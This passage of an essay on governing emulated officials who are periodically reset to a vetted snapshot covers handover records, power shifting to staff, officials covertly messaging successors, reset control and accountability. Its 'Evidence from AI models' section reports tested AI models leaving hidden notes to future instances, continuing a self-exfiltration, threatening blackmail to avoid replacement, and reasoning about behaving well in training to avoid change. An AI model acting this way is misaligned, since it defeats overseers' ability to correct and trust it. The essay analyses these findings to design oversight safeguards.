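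But nobody could have trained the first regulator of battery plants in the lessons of battery fires that had not yet happened. Under a rollback rule, the first official to deal with a new problem forgets it at the next reset. Testing many copies also means deleting most of them, which Shulman's self-sacrificing emulations would accept but an ordinary candidate might not.

The agency could instead keep an experienced version of the official without giving it power. At the end of a run, technicians would restore the head from the snapshot as usual and move the outgoing state to an advisory post, where it could answer questions but not sign anything. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a reset mind might use this kind of knowledge. The institution would start several copies of the mind, inform them in different ways, let some comment on how to inform the others, and then have them discuss the decision.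 A head with an experienced adviser could do a smaller version of this by asking a second copy, which hasn't heard the adviser, to judge the same case from the case documents.

The adviser would still have influence, and it would know better than anybody which arguments the head finds convincing. If it drifted during its run, its advice will reflect that drift. But a recommendation that the head has to accept in writing, with reasons, is easier to check than an unannounced change in the head's own preferences. The adviser's knowledge would also go out of date, so the agency would need to replace it or keep a growing number of former selves as advisers.

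Much of what an agency learns is kept in inspection manuals, software and staff habits, which remain when its head is rolled back. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker for a licensing agency than for, say, a treaty negotiator, whose skill is mostly personal.

### Four ways to pass on what the official knew

The handover record is the cheapest design and the easiest to control, because auditors can read every word before the successor does. But it leaves out whatever the head can't put into words, and it can preserve errors because they look official. Good editing would help. In Ought's experiment, players began labelling their notes to show later players which parts to skip, and one reader suggested giving some players the sole job of tidying. An agency could employ an editor who cuts the record to a fixed length and asks for evidence behind every judgement of a person, though the outgoing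 head might still slip something past that editor.

Overlapping officials can teach each other what the record leaves out. On a board with staggered rollbacks, a restored member can ask colleagues why they turned down an application and watch them handle the next one. An agency with a single head could get a similar benefit by starting the successor a month before it stops the predecessor. The successor would watch the predecessor work, then take over the signing while the predecessor watched. Skill and knowledge of people would pass much better this way than on paper, but so would attitudes. A predecessor that has grown fond of a company director will introduce the director as a friend, and a successor with the same tastes is likely to agree. The overlap also requires an extra month of running time, during which the staff could exploit disagreements between the two heads.

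Permanent staff preserve the agency's memory through every rollback. They know about informal promises and can tell the successor within an hour which matters are urgent. The agency already employs them, so this design adds no expense. The risk is that they end up running the agency while the head only signs off on their decisions.

Ideally, a rollback would restore the official together with a few chosen memories, keeping the gas storage rule and leaving out the fondness for the director, but no one seems to have published a method for doing this. Hanson's point about merging minds counts against it, since moving one year's learning into an earlier state is a merger of that kind. *AGI and Lock-in* points to a deeper obstacle. Humans seem to store their values as a distributed combination of "heuristics, intuitions, and patterns of thought", so a technician could not simply copy the useful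 knowledge and leave the values behind. For example, part of knowing that an inspector is unreliable may be a readiness to distrust people like him.

Technicians could instead give the official selected experiences, which would need no new understanding of the brain. Before taking office, the successor would live through staged versions of chosen episodes from the previous run, such as the meeting at which the inspector's figures were discredited, and so would remember them in the normal way. This would take longer than reading, and some of the detail would be invented. It would also give great power to whoever chose the episodes, because people tend to doubt what they have seen less than what they have read.

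### How power moves to people who remember

Term limits in American state legislatures repeatedly remove experience from one part of a government while the rest keeps it. In the early 1990s, 21 states adopted them, and 15 still had them in 2011. Critics warned that inexperienced legislators would lose influence to governors, career officials and lobbyists.

For *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002. Term limits had almost no effect on the backgrounds or ideology of the people who won office, but they increased the power of governors and the bureaucracy over what legislatures produced, and they weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs.

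Niemi and Rulison's research review, *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (2011), attributes much of the shift to information. Legislators relied on what governors and career officials knew because those officials had dealt with the issues for longer. Legislators also supervised agencies less, largely because they lacked experience. In California, researchers for the policy institute PPIC found that oversight of the executive had declined significantly and that the legislature had become less likely to alter the governor's budget.

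Not everyone who remembers what a rolled-back official has forgotten gains from the rollback. Strickland and Crosson (2022), in *K Street on main*, studied lobbying in all the states over 28 years. Fewer lobbyists represented many clients at once where legislative turnover was high, and also where there were term limits. Strickland and Crosson argue that such lobbyists sell their relationships with particular legislators, which end when the legislators leave. A rollback would end such a relationship only on the agency head's side.

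The evidence on leaders is mixed as well. Laine Shay found that the strictest term limits were associated with an 11% increase in the tools legislatures delegated to their Speaker (summarised in LSE, 2020). Shay looked at formal powers, while Carey and colleagues asked legislators about influence, so both results may be right. Inexperienced members may give more formal powers to a leader who still loses arguments with the governor.

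The people who matter most for an emulated official are its own staff, and the critics' case about staff is weaker. Carey, Niemi and Powell's earlier book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, found that power moved to governors and only "possibly" to legislative staff. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that legislatures with term limits made better or worse policy. In California, bills under term limits were broader and more complex, perhaps because members relied more on staff to draft them.

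Niemi and Rulison expected limits on time in office to hurt executives less than legislators, because executives usually have a dedicated staff and more previous experience. The agency head would have these advantages too, but it might still be worse off than a governor. A governor's staff meet one newcomer every few years, and the newcomer often brings trusted people along. The agency's staff would receive the same newcomer after every rollback and, without meaning any harm, would get very good at handling it in its first week. An inspector who disliked an instruction given in October could also put it off until the rollback in January, just as ambitious politicians, according to Niemi and Rulison, wait for a term limit to remove a strong incumbent.

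If staff do gain influence this way, some decisions will move from the head, whom the rule protects against drift, to people who can drift like anyone else. Examiners tested the head in 3,000 staged situations but did not test the chief of staff that way. A legislature could respond as the states did, with better training and more experienced aides, but more experienced aides would make the head more dependent on people who remember what the rollback erased.

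### The agency head's first month, twice

Suppose first that the agency relies on the handover record. The successor reads 60 pages on its first morning, and by noon it knows about the two weeks' notice it promised the industry association and has a list of nine urgent cases. It also reads that one inspector's reports need checking, and that the company with tidy applications "can be handled quickly". The record supports the first remark with a table of discrepancies and gives no evidence for the second, but the successor believes both because it wrote both.

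In its second week, the restored official approves an extension for a refinery. Its predecessor had been uneasy about the refinery's manager since a phone call in the spring but never found a way to put this in writing. In the third week, the restored official spends two days trying to work out why the fast track for clean paperwork exists and finds only the official reasons. By the end of the month it is working at nearly full speed, having lost roughly the twenty days assumed earlier. The tidy company has had an easy month. An editor who asked for evidence would have cut that line.

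Suppose the agency's chief of staff has served for nine years and briefs the head after each rollback. The restored head is useful by Wednesday. The chief of staff explains the situation with the inspector in two minutes and mentions that the refinery's manager has always seemed evasive, so the head sends someone to look. The head signs forty decisions in the first week, thirty-eight of them as the staff recommended. The lost days fall from twenty to about five. On the illustrative figures for drift, that would halve the total loss at the best interval between rollbacks.

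In the third week the head reads the rules on the fast track and wants to abolish it. The chief of staff replies that the head raised the same objection last year and eventually agreed to keep it. That may be true, but the head may have changed its mind because it liked the director, or because the chief of staff talked it out of the idea then too. The head can't remember, and it seems foolish to spend a week on a question it has apparently already settled, so it keeps the fast track.

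The agency could find out how often this happens by having two copies of the snapshot decide the same week of cases, one briefed from the edited record and the other by the chief of staff. The source of the briefing matters little when both copies reach the same decision. When they differ, it will often be because the chief of staff knew more, but someone outside the agency should still review those cases, starting with the ones in which the copy briefed by the chief of staff was more lenient.

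## Whether officials would try to reach their successors

The handover record contains only what the agency allows, but an official might want to pass on more. If she managed to, some of her drift could survive the rollback. Participants in the "Gandhi-Einstein" discussion worried that a resentful run might do this. How serious the risk is depends on what the official wants in her last weeks and what her successor does on the first morning.

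### Reasons to write and reasons not to

A mine inspector in the last week of her run may have started a prosecution that will take two more years. That gives her little reason to send her successor a private message, because the handover record is meant for passing on unfinished work.

Discovering wrongdoing would give her a much better reason to try to reach her successor. Suppose she learns that someone in the ministry warns mining companies before surprise inspections, and that the same ministry edits the record. She would expect the editors to cut her account, and most people would want her to get it to her successor anyway.

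Loyalty is a harder motive to defend. One of her deputies backed her against the minister at some risk to his career, and she told him he would get the northern region. The rollback will remove her gratitude, but he will still expect it. She has also come to believe that an anonymous complaint justifies closing a mine for a day, and she may doubt that a table of figures will convince a successor who hasn't sat with the miners' families. Or she may want something of the year to last. People write diaries and letters to their grandchildren without any plan to influence policy. But rollbacks are partly meant to remove fondness for particular people, so examiners can't assume that even an affectionate letter is harmless.

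She also has reasons not to leave a note. The examiners told her about the rule before the save, and she still remembers accepting it. Shulman thinks some people's values would let them sincerely accept deletion. He gives the example of a soldier willing to die for her country, who might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. An inspector who felt that way about her office would probably see a secret note as a betrayal of it.

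Few candidates may be like that. In *Robin Hanson's Ems* (Computational Complexity, 2016), the reviewer doubts that emulated humans would want the short lives Hanson describes. Hanson replied that he was assuming cultural adaptation more than rationality. Cultures can get people to accept hard things, but the first emulated officials would have grown up among living people and would probably have ordinary feelings about losing a year.

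The inspector may also trust her successor, who has the same judgement and will probably draw the same conclusion from the complaint figures. Or by December she may be tired of mines and happy to leave them to someone else.

### Whether "someone else" is the right description

An official who thinks of her successor as herself is like a patient about to lose a year's memory. Leaving a note would feel natural to her, and she might resent a rule against it. An official who thinks of her successor as a different person has less reason to write for her own sake, but she may still care what happens after she is gone, as people do when they write wills.

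Shulman distinguishes an emulation's copy-descendants, which start from its current state, from its copy-siblings, which start from a common ancestor. The successor is the outgoing official's sibling, because both started from the snapshot. The outgoing official has no descendants unless technicians restart her archived state. So if she cares only about her own future selves, she'll care little about the successor and will try to prevent the rollback rather than leave the successor messages.

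Shulman also argues that an emulation who cares equally about the copies she is about to make would want them to care equally about one another. This applies to a candidate just before the save, since every run will descend from her. A legislature would want this too, because officials who cared about later runs would write careful records and have less reason to resist the reset. But they would also have more reason to help their successors privately. If examiners pick candidates who accept rollback calmly, they may be picking people who badly want to talk to the next run.

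### Why drift makes the motive stronger

Suppose an official wants her successor to adopt some policy. Let p be the chance that the successor adopts it after reading only the authorised record, and q the chance if the successor also receives a private message from her. If V is the value she places on the policy being adopted, the message is worth V(q − p) to her.

An inspector with good evidence for her policy can put that evidence in the record. Her p might be 0.9 and her q 0.95, so the message would be worth 0.05V. An inspector who is lenient with a company because she likes its director has no such evidence. Her p might be 0.1 and her q 0.5, so the message would be worth 0.4V, eight times as much.

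The successor is the official as she was when vetted, so a drifted official who honestly explained what she wants would tend not to persuade her. She therefore has a reason to mislead her successor as well as to write to her. But an official who has become lazy wouldn't bother, and one who has learned to take bribes gains nothing if her successor takes them too. The dangerous cases are officials who have become attached to people or causes, including sincere converts who don't believe they have drifted.

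The gap between p and q is also large for the inspector who found the leak in the ministry, because the editors would cut her account. A private message is therefore good evidence of a strong motive, but examiners would still have to find out what the motive was.

### What the successor would do with a message

The successor wakes with the values the examiners approved, and as far as she can remember, she accepted the rule yesterday. She knows that the official who wrote the message has just spent a year in power, and that the rule exists because a year in power can change people. This should incline her to report the message.

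She might also suspect a test. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, and he thinks that suspecting they are in one would make them especially loyal when something unusual happens. An agency could encourage this suspicion by planting messages. If real predecessors leave a message in 5% of runs and the agency plants one in 20%, a successor who finds a message should think it 80% likely to be a plant. The agency would also learn how often she reports them. But she may dismiss a true warning as another test, so the people who receive her reports should not know which messages are plants.

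There are also reasons to expect the successor to keep quiet about a message. It would be written in her own style and argue the way she does, and she has never had to verify a message from herself. Once she has read it, only another rollback could make her forget it. If the writer accuses the people who take the reports, a conscientious successor would have good reason to hesitate, so she should have at least two independent places to report to.

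A message can only be reported if someone recognises it as one, and the similarity between the official and her successor may make that harder. Two strangers who want to communicate privately first have to agree on what their signs mean, which gives an examiner a chance to catch them. The official and her successor can skip that step because they share every memory up to the snapshot. Wording that looks neutral to an editor may mean more to the successor. Hanson expects emulations to trust copies of the same person more than people now trust their families or identical twins.

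An official could also influence her successor unintentionally. The successor could pick up her predecessor's mood from an honest record and mistake it for a hunch of her own, so she wouldn't know to report it.

### Evidence from AI models

AI models are the closest thing in use today to rolled-back officials. Each new task typically starts from the same trained state, and the model keeps nothing from earlier tasks except what someone has written down for it.

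Anthropic's 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes tests that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, ran for the company on an early version. Apollo found cases where the model left hidden notes to future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions, but thought the attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic adds that most of the tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", that the scenarios had artificial elements, and that the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic believed the finished model behaved roughly like other models in use, but had no results from the same tests to confirm this.

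Another finding in the card is relevant to how a successor might treat a message. In a fictional scenario, testers told the model that it had already copied itself off the company's servers without permission, that a file described its earlier efforts, and that it should continue. The model followed the file without questioning whether it should. Anthropic found that models generally avoided starting such escapes, but this model generally continued one once it believed it had begun. The company attributes this to excessive deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model. A restored official with the same weakness might complete a predecessor's scheme even if she would never have started it herself.

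The card also has some evidence on motive. In other tests, the model read fictional emails implying that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair, more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. This fits the idea that a larger gap in values gives a stronger motive. But the model still made the threat in 84% of trials when the replacement shared its values, so shared values were far from enough to prevent it. The testers had deliberately left the model no other way to avoid replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

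*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports something closer to planning for successors. The two Apollo researchers noticed, in transcripts of standard behavioural tests, that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. They had not tried to elicit this, and the test settings did not mention training or future models. In some transcripts the model reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action taken now and make similar actions more likely later.

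GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, by behaving well in training to avoid being changed and then acting differently afterwards. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3 developed the habit from learning to think about how its training tasks were scored. A forum post, *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, adds that models sometimes describe later versions as future versions of themselves.

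These findings support few conclusions about human beings, because the testers supplied the motive in several of the scenarios, and Anthropic suspects that some of the goals early versions of Claude Opus 4 stated came from published research transcripts in its training data. The findings show that a system can think about its successors when nobody has raised the subject, and that a successor may follow its predecessor's notes uncritically. Examiners could test copies of a candidate for both behaviors.

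GLM-5.3's reasoning has no direct counterpart under a strict rollback rule, because nothing an official does in office changes the snapshot. It would have one if examiners sometimes renewed the snapshot from a good run. A drifted official could then pass her values to every later run without leaving a message, by seeming well behaved until the examiners approved her.

### Safeguards and what they cost

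Shulman put his treaty monitors inside an open-source program that would protect them from tampering, gave each an independent way to alert the outside world, and kept their public messages short to prevent hidden codes. Short messages suit monitors who mainly have to report whether a country is cheating, but an official has a year's work to hand over. A one-page public record could list the mine inspector's urgent cases, but it couldn't name the miners who complained in confidence or describe her evidence against a company that doesn't know she is investigating it. The companies would also read the record and learn what her successor didn't know. The inspectorate could seal part of it for five years, but then the public couldn't check that part while it mattered.

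A fixed form can be longer and still leave little room for private meaning. For each case, the inspector would enter its number, stage, next deadline and any promises she has made. Her successor wouldn't learn anything the form's designers failed to foresee, such as a suspicion about a manager that doesn't yet belong to any case. A box for other remarks would let her record the suspicion, but it would also let her include private meaning. She could also still influence her successor by choosing which cases to mark urgent, so staff might have to fill in part of the form from the files.

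Alternatively, a third party could rewrite the inspector's notes in different words, keeping the facts. This would remove anything that depended on exact phrasing, and much of the unintended mood. The successor would find the notes harder to read than if they were in her own words, and some fine distinctions would be lost. For example, the inspector may mean different things by "I'm fairly sure" and "I'd bet on it", while an editor may treat them as the same. An editor who knows little about mines will also introduce mistakes, and one who knows a lot may let their own opinions affect the text.

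Another copy of the snapshot is the reader most likely to find a meaning that outsiders miss. Examiners could give the record to a fresh copy and to a mining expert who has never met the inspector, and have each decide the same twenty cases before and after reading it. If the record changes the copy's decisions much more than the expert's, it might contain a private message. It might also just be a good record, since notes help most when the reader thinks like the writer, so cutting every passage that had this effect would remove much of what made the record useful. Examiners should also rely more on the copy's decisions than on its opinion of the record, because it may sympathise with the writer.

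An open channel for warnings would weaken officials' motive to send secret ones. The law could let an official send a signed statement of any length to a court or an independent auditor, who would have to investigate it and either pass the substance to the successor or explain in writing why not. The inspector who found the leak would then have no need for a secret message, and an official who wrote one anyway would find it harder to justify. Claude Opus 4's preference for pleading over blackmail is weak evidence that an open channel can reduce the use of worse ones.

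The main drawback of this channel is delay. While the auditor investigates, the successor may keep sharing plans for surprise inspections with the person who leaks them. An official who only wants some part of her run to last could leave a letter to be opened after she leaves the post for good.

None of this stops colleagues from talking. The deputy can tell the successor about the northern region himself, in whatever version suits him.

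The safeguards also slow the successor down. By the earlier figures, ten extra days of catching up would reduce the official's output by about two more percentage points. That loss seems acceptable for an official who can close a mine on her own authority. If a board already reviews the official's decisions, the fixed form and the open channel are probably enough.

### The inspector who reports and forgets

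For some jobs, an institution can almost completely prevent officials from communicating privately with their successors. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector with full access to a privately owned computer. It reports whether it found criminal activity and then discards its memories of the inspection, so the owner's lawful secrets don't leak. They suggest that its source code could be open so that everyone could verify how it works. Hanson would use his short-lived copies for auditing and counselling in much the same way as for police work.

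An inspector that could only answer yes or no for each of ten listed offences could produce just 1,024 different reports, which leaves hardly any room for a private message and none for an explanation. A court would want evidence, so a "yes" could at most justify an ordinary search. The inspector would never notice that three companies in a row had the same false gauge reading, because it would have forgotten the first two. Somebody else would have to find such patterns in reports that contain almost no detail.

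Hanson applies a similar idea to persuasion. If one emulation wants to show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know", they put a short-lived copy of each into a "safe" that lets out only one bit of information, such as a yes or a no. He expects rulers to use safes to reassure wary citizens.

The inspectorate could use a safe at the end of a run. A copy of the outgoing inspector would tell a fresh copy of the snapshot everything, including the informants' names and what the miners' families said. The fresh copy would then answer one question, whether she would now close mines for a day on anonymous complaints, and the successor would receive only the answer. Suppose the fresh copy says yes 90% of the time when the inspector changed her mind through honest learning, and 20% of the time when she drifted, because she knows how to persuade a copy of herself. If examiners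 thought learning and drift equally likely beforehand, a yes would raise the chance of learning to about 82%. That would be useful evidence, but the successor would be closing mines because of a one-word answer from a conversation she can't look up.

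## Controlling the reset and keeping officials answerable

The mine inspector can influence her successor only by getting a message past the editors of the handover record, but whoever controls the rollback decides when the successor starts and from which file.

### How a minister could abuse the reset

Suppose the minister for mining may order a rollback whenever he thinks one is needed, and the inspector discovers that someone in his office warns companies before surprise inspections. If he dismissed her, she could go to a newspaper, and people would ask why she had left. If he orders a rollback, she is back at work the next morning with no memory of the discovery. He can say that she had begun to drift, which is hard to disprove because her distrust of the ministry does make her different from the inspector the examiners vetted. The threat of a rollback may be enough to keep her quiet,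 since an inspector who values her year in office has a reason not to annoy anyone who can erase it.

A minister who could delay rollbacks would let them go ahead when the official had become troublesome and postpone them when she had become friendly, so the longest runs would be the ones that had drifted in his favour. He would usually have a respectable reason to wait, such as an unfinished inquiry or a flood. The power to delay looks milder partly because, on the earlier illustrative figures, doubling the best interval raises the average loss by only a quarter, but that figure doesn't account for the minister choosing which rollbacks to delay.

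Choosing which file to restore is probably the most dangerous power, because outsiders would notice so little. Training and testing may leave thousands of saved states of the same person, including copies that accepted a bribe in a test. If the minister had one of those restored, the official would still have the right name, voice and childhood memories. Checking the file's cryptographic fingerprint would expose the switch, but only if someone independent of the minister computes it from the file the technicians actually load. If the minister also decides which run becomes the new standard when the snapshot is renewed, he can lawfully get a similar result by picking the run that suited him.

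### Courts, keyholders and clocks

Legislatures have faced versions of this problem with living officials. A 1914 US law let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired one member, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, without alleging any of these. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing 6–3 and overturned the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Governors of the Federal Reserve remain an exception, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Supreme Court backs Trump purge of regulatory agencies—except for Federal Reserve* (2026).

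People who favour removal at will argue that an elected president should control those who carry out the law, and answer to voters for what they do. The argument is weaker for rollbacks. Voters can see a firing, and the president usually needs the Senate's consent to fill the post permanently. A rollback leaves the same person in the post, so voters may not notice it, and it needs nobody's consent. A president who may fire an official at will could also claim that restoring one is a lesser step that needs no reason either. A statute could forbid this, but it might not hold, since the protection for trade commissioners was also a statute.

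When South Korea's parliament impeaches a president, their powers are suspended at once, and the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove or reinstate the president. The court reinstated Roh Moo-hyun in 2004 after about two months and removed Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025 after almost four.

A legislature could treat emulated officials similarly. When somebody alleges drift, technicians would pause the official, a deputy would take over, and a court would decide whether to resume the run or restore the snapshot. A mistaken pause wastes some time, but the official forgets nothing. The court would also have to hear the official before ruling. This may be the best protection against a minister with something to hide, because erasing the inspector's memory of the leak gains him little once she has put it on the record. The drawbacks are that courts are slow, judges have no special skill at telling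 drift from learning, and a government can appoint friendly judges.

Joint control divides the decision to reset an official among people who are unlikely to want the same thing. Under the US Constitution's 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend a president's powers, but if the president objects and they insist, keeping the president out requires a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress. Bostrom and Shulman want several stakeholders to supervise and control any autonomous military or security force, so that nobody can use it for a coup. The digital key that authorises an emulated official's rollback could be split among five people, such as a judge, an auditor and members of rival parties.

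Requiring more of the five keyholders to agree makes an improper early rollback less likely but makes it easier to postpone a proper one. Suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the power, independently of the others. If any three can order a rollback, the chance of an improper order is about 0.9%, and so is the chance that enough keyholders would block a proper one. If all five must agree, the chance of an improper order falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one keyholder would block a proper rollback rises to 41%. The keyholders must also be independent in practice. If the governing party appoints three of them, requiring three keys gives no protection against that party.

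An automatic schedule avoids the blocking problem because nobody has to agree to the reset. An American president's term ends at noon on 20 January whether or not anyone acts, and an emulated official's authority could lapse in the same way. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for balancing power between states, companies, people and AI systems, recommends sunset clauses on the authority of AI systems to make decisions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a mechanism that could enforce such a clause. It proposes legal entities run by AI systems, where an action counts in law only if it carries the entity's secure digital certificate. The agency head's certificate could expire on the last day of each run, with a new one valid only for an official restored from the approved file. If a minister then postponed the rollback to keep an ally in office, the ally could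 no longer issue valid licences.

The clock has its own weaknesses. Whoever maintains the software that issues the certificates could tamper with it, and an official run at a faster speed could live through extra subjective months between two calendar dates. An automatic system would also keep restoring a snapshot after examiners had found a serious fault in it, so some authority needs the power to withdraw the snapshot.

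The three kinds of control fit different powers. A clock suits scheduled rollbacks, since the main danger there is delay. Early rollbacks should need a court hearing, but any two of the five keyholders, say, could briefly pause the official in the meantime. Replacing the snapshot should need most of the keys, including at least one held by the opposition. Archiving the official's final state before a rollback would help with all of this, because a court that later found the rollback improper could ask the erased official what she had known. A minister might also want to interrogate the archived minds, so the court should hold the archive.

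### What outsiders learn that the official forgets

Even a perfectly controlled reset gives an advantage to everyone who keeps their memories, including the agency's own staff. Lobbyists and foreign governments are a bigger problem, because some of them are looking for a weakness.

Bostrom and Shulman's warning about exact copies assumed that an attacker could experiment on some copies and use the results on others. A lobbyist can do this without stealing a file, because the agency restores the same mind every January. The lobbyist can try flattery one year and a story about lost jobs the next. A living official who had thrown the lobbyist out of the office would remember it, but the restored official has no memory of earlier visits.

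Suppose the lobbyist tries one new approach per run, and each has a 5% chance of being one that works on this person. The chance that at least one works within 20 runs is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The chance would be the same under rotation, but the lobbyist would learn little from a success with one head about what would work on the next. Under a rollback rule, the lobbyist can repeat what worked. If it works every time, the lobbyist can expect nearly eight successes over 20 runs, compared with one under rotation. Over 100 runs, the lobbyist can expect about 81 successes under rollback and five under rotation.

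Those numbers overstate the lobbyist's chances in one way, since an approach may depend on circumstances that change from year to year. But they understate the risk from attackers who work together or have more time. Five companies that share notes can try 20 approaches in four runs. A foreign intelligence service can try several a year, keep careful records and wait decades. An official with no exploitable weakness would be safe from all of them, but examiners can't certify that any official is free of such weaknesses.

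Repeating an argument can expose the lobbyist, though. Auditors who keep the files from every run can look for an argument that first appeared in the ninth run and then came up again in the opening weeks of the tenth and eleventh. If they notice an argument 30% of the time it is used, and warn every later successor, it will work about three times on average before somebody stops it. This requires a complete log of who contacted the official and what they said, so unlogged meetings would have to end. An outside auditor should keep the log, since the staff may have friends among the lobbyists.

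A second copy of the official could also decide a sample of cases from the written file, without meeting the applicant or their lobbyist. If the first copy grants a licence and the second refuses it, someone should find out what happened in the meeting. Majority votes among copies that heard the same pitch would be much less useful, because the copies would share any error it caused.

The testers may fall for the pitch as well. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if even a few testers suspect this has happened, the institution could reset the testers along with the system they were testing. Only testers who are software can be reset. For others, a filter might help. The paper also describes weak AI systems that recognise arguments known to cause trouble and keep them away from the institution's decision-makers, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest AI guardians for people exposed to extreme persuasion.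 A guardian could read each submission to the agency and replace a tearful letter with a list of its factual claims. But a true and urgent warning may look very like a manipulative one, and whoever sets the filter gains some control over what the official can believe.

Other remedies change the official being targeted. If the agency draws each year's head at random from three vetted people, an approach that works on only one of them will work about a third of the time. Renewing the snapshot may also stop a known approach from working, but renewal carries risks.

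### Whether a successor can answer for forgotten acts

Suppose that the agency head, in its sixth run, licensed a plant as a favour to the plant's friendly director. Technicians restored the snapshot in January, and the plant exploded in March. When investigators show the head the licence, it has no memory of signing it, because the snapshot was taken before that run.

The philosopher John Locke gave the classic argument for letting the successor off. He held that a person extends only as far as consciousness does, so people's past acts are their own only if they can be conscious of having done them. He compared punishing the waking Socrates for what he thought while asleep, and never knew about, to punishing a man for something his twin did. Locke explained that courts punish drunkards for acts they can't remember because the court can prove the act, but the drunkard can't prove he has forgotten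 it. On Judgment Day, he thought, nobody would have to answer for what they knew nothing of.

Locke thought a court could punish a drunkard for acts he had forgotten because he couldn't prove he had forgotten them. That reason doesn't apply after a rollback, because the technicians' log proves the forgetting. On Locke's account, the successor and every other run of the snapshot would still answer for a lie told to the examiners during vetting, because they remember everything up to the snapshot.

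American law gives memory less weight. Vernon Madison was sentenced to death for killing a police officer in 1985. After several strokes, he had dementia and said he could no longer remember the crime. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), a five-to-three majority of the US Supreme Court held that forgetting a crime does not by itself make an execution unconstitutional. The test is whether the prisoner can rationally understand why the state wants to punish him. Justice Kagan wrote that people can understand the Civil War without remembering it, and that you could understand being sent home on your first day of school for hitting a classmate if your mother told you about it. The court sent Madison's case back to Alabama because it wasn't sure the judge there had realised that dementia, as well as delusions, could prevent such understanding.

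An emulated official would pass this test easily, since it could read the file on the sixth run and understand why people were angry. But the ruling assumes that Madison was the man who committed the murder, and the equivalent assumption about the restored official is in dispute. Madison committed the murder and then lost the memory of it, while the restored official comes from a state saved before the favour happened. Punishing that official looks more like punishing someone for what they would have done than punishing a murderer who has forgotten the crime.

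One could reply that the sixth run was one of the snapshot's futures, and that the candidate accepted the post knowing that runs would follow. Someone who thinks of all the runs as one career may feel responsible for them all, much as people feel ashamed of things they did while drunk. That might justify expecting an apology from the successor, but it seems a weak basis for a prison sentence.

The Supreme Court also said that a prisoner who can't keep new memories, and soon forgets even what others tell him about the crime, may lack the understanding the Constitution requires. An official restored every hour would be in roughly that position. One restored every year would not, but if a rollback came halfway through a two-year sentence, someone would have to explain the sentence to the prisoner again.

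Questioning the successor would not help investigators, because only the official as it was at the end of the sixth run remembers granting the favour. If the agency archived that state, a court could restart it, question it and perhaps put it on trial. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends independent oversight bodies with subpoena power over AI, and for an emulated official that power would have to cover the archive. A legislature should therefore require archiving for as long as a prosecution is possible, and prohibit any rollback that would destroy the last copy of a suspect. Whether a court may restart a mind only to punish it depends partly on what the candidate agreed to.

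The successor can still lose the job. The sixth run is strong evidence of what the same person would do again, so the examiners may withdraw the snapshot without deciding whether anybody deserves blame. The same reasoning applies to credit. If the mine inspector's third run prevented a disaster, it would be odd to give her successor a medal for bravery she can't recall, but reasonable to reappoint the successor because of that run.

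### Sanctions on the person, the line and the office

Punishment is also supposed to deter, and an official who knows she will forget may be hard to deter. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people's personalities, conjectures that agents who know they can have the consequences of their actions undone will, over long periods, come to behave differently from agents who can't. The paper offers no proof and allows that the conjecture may fail. Emulated officials would at least meet the condition of knowing, since the examiners tell them about the resets.

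Punishing the person who committed the misconduct is the fairest sanction but also the easiest to escape, because it must be imposed either before the rollback or on the archived state afterwards. An official has very little to lose in her last week unless she expects to be archived and possibly tried rather than deleted.

A sanction on the whole line of copies reaches further. Bostrom and Shulman note that we already hold people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that copies of an AI may resemble each other more than a person resembles their younger self. They suggest that such copies might share rights and responsibilities. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) simulates one version of this for artificial agents. A new copy inherits its source's standing commitment but not its money or later history, and a task assigned to the lineage becomes one duty that all the copies share. Whichever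 copy performs the task is paid, and the duty ends for the rest. The simulation shows that software can carry out such rules, but it provides no evidence about their drawbacks.

Holding later runs responsible for what earlier runs did works well for promises. If the agency head promised the industry association two weeks' notice, that promise would bind every later run until one of them lawfully withdrew it. The approach works less well for punishment, because it punishes innocent runs. A milder version would hold back part of the official's pay in a fund for the whole line of runs and reduce the fund after each proven abuse. That would deter an official who cares about later runs, but not one who has come to care only about a friend or a cause. Bostrom and Shulman expect the threat of personal punishment to fail against minds that will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest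 aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created the minds.

The third option is to make the office pay. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing the wrong AI won't deter the one that misbehaved, and that it is hard even to say where one AI ends and another begins. They propose a legal entity that can own property and be sued in its own name, so that the AI systems running it lose resources they need when it breaks the law. A licensing agency already works somewhat like this. The families of people killed in the explosion could sue it and collect compensation without anyone having to decide whether the successor is the same person. But the compensation would come from taxpayers, and a head who had done a friend a favour might not care much about the agency's budget.

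Arbel and colleagues also want every act of an AI traced to a human who could have prevented it. For an emulated official, those people would include the examiners who approved the snapshot, the minister who postponed a reset and the director who asked for the favour. All of them remember what they did, and ordinary law can deter them. After the explosion, the sensible order would be to compensate the families from the agency's budget, prosecute the director, question the archived official, and keep its successor away from licences until the examiners have run new tests, though an innocent successor might well lose the post this way.

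### Whether rollback could make a regime permanent

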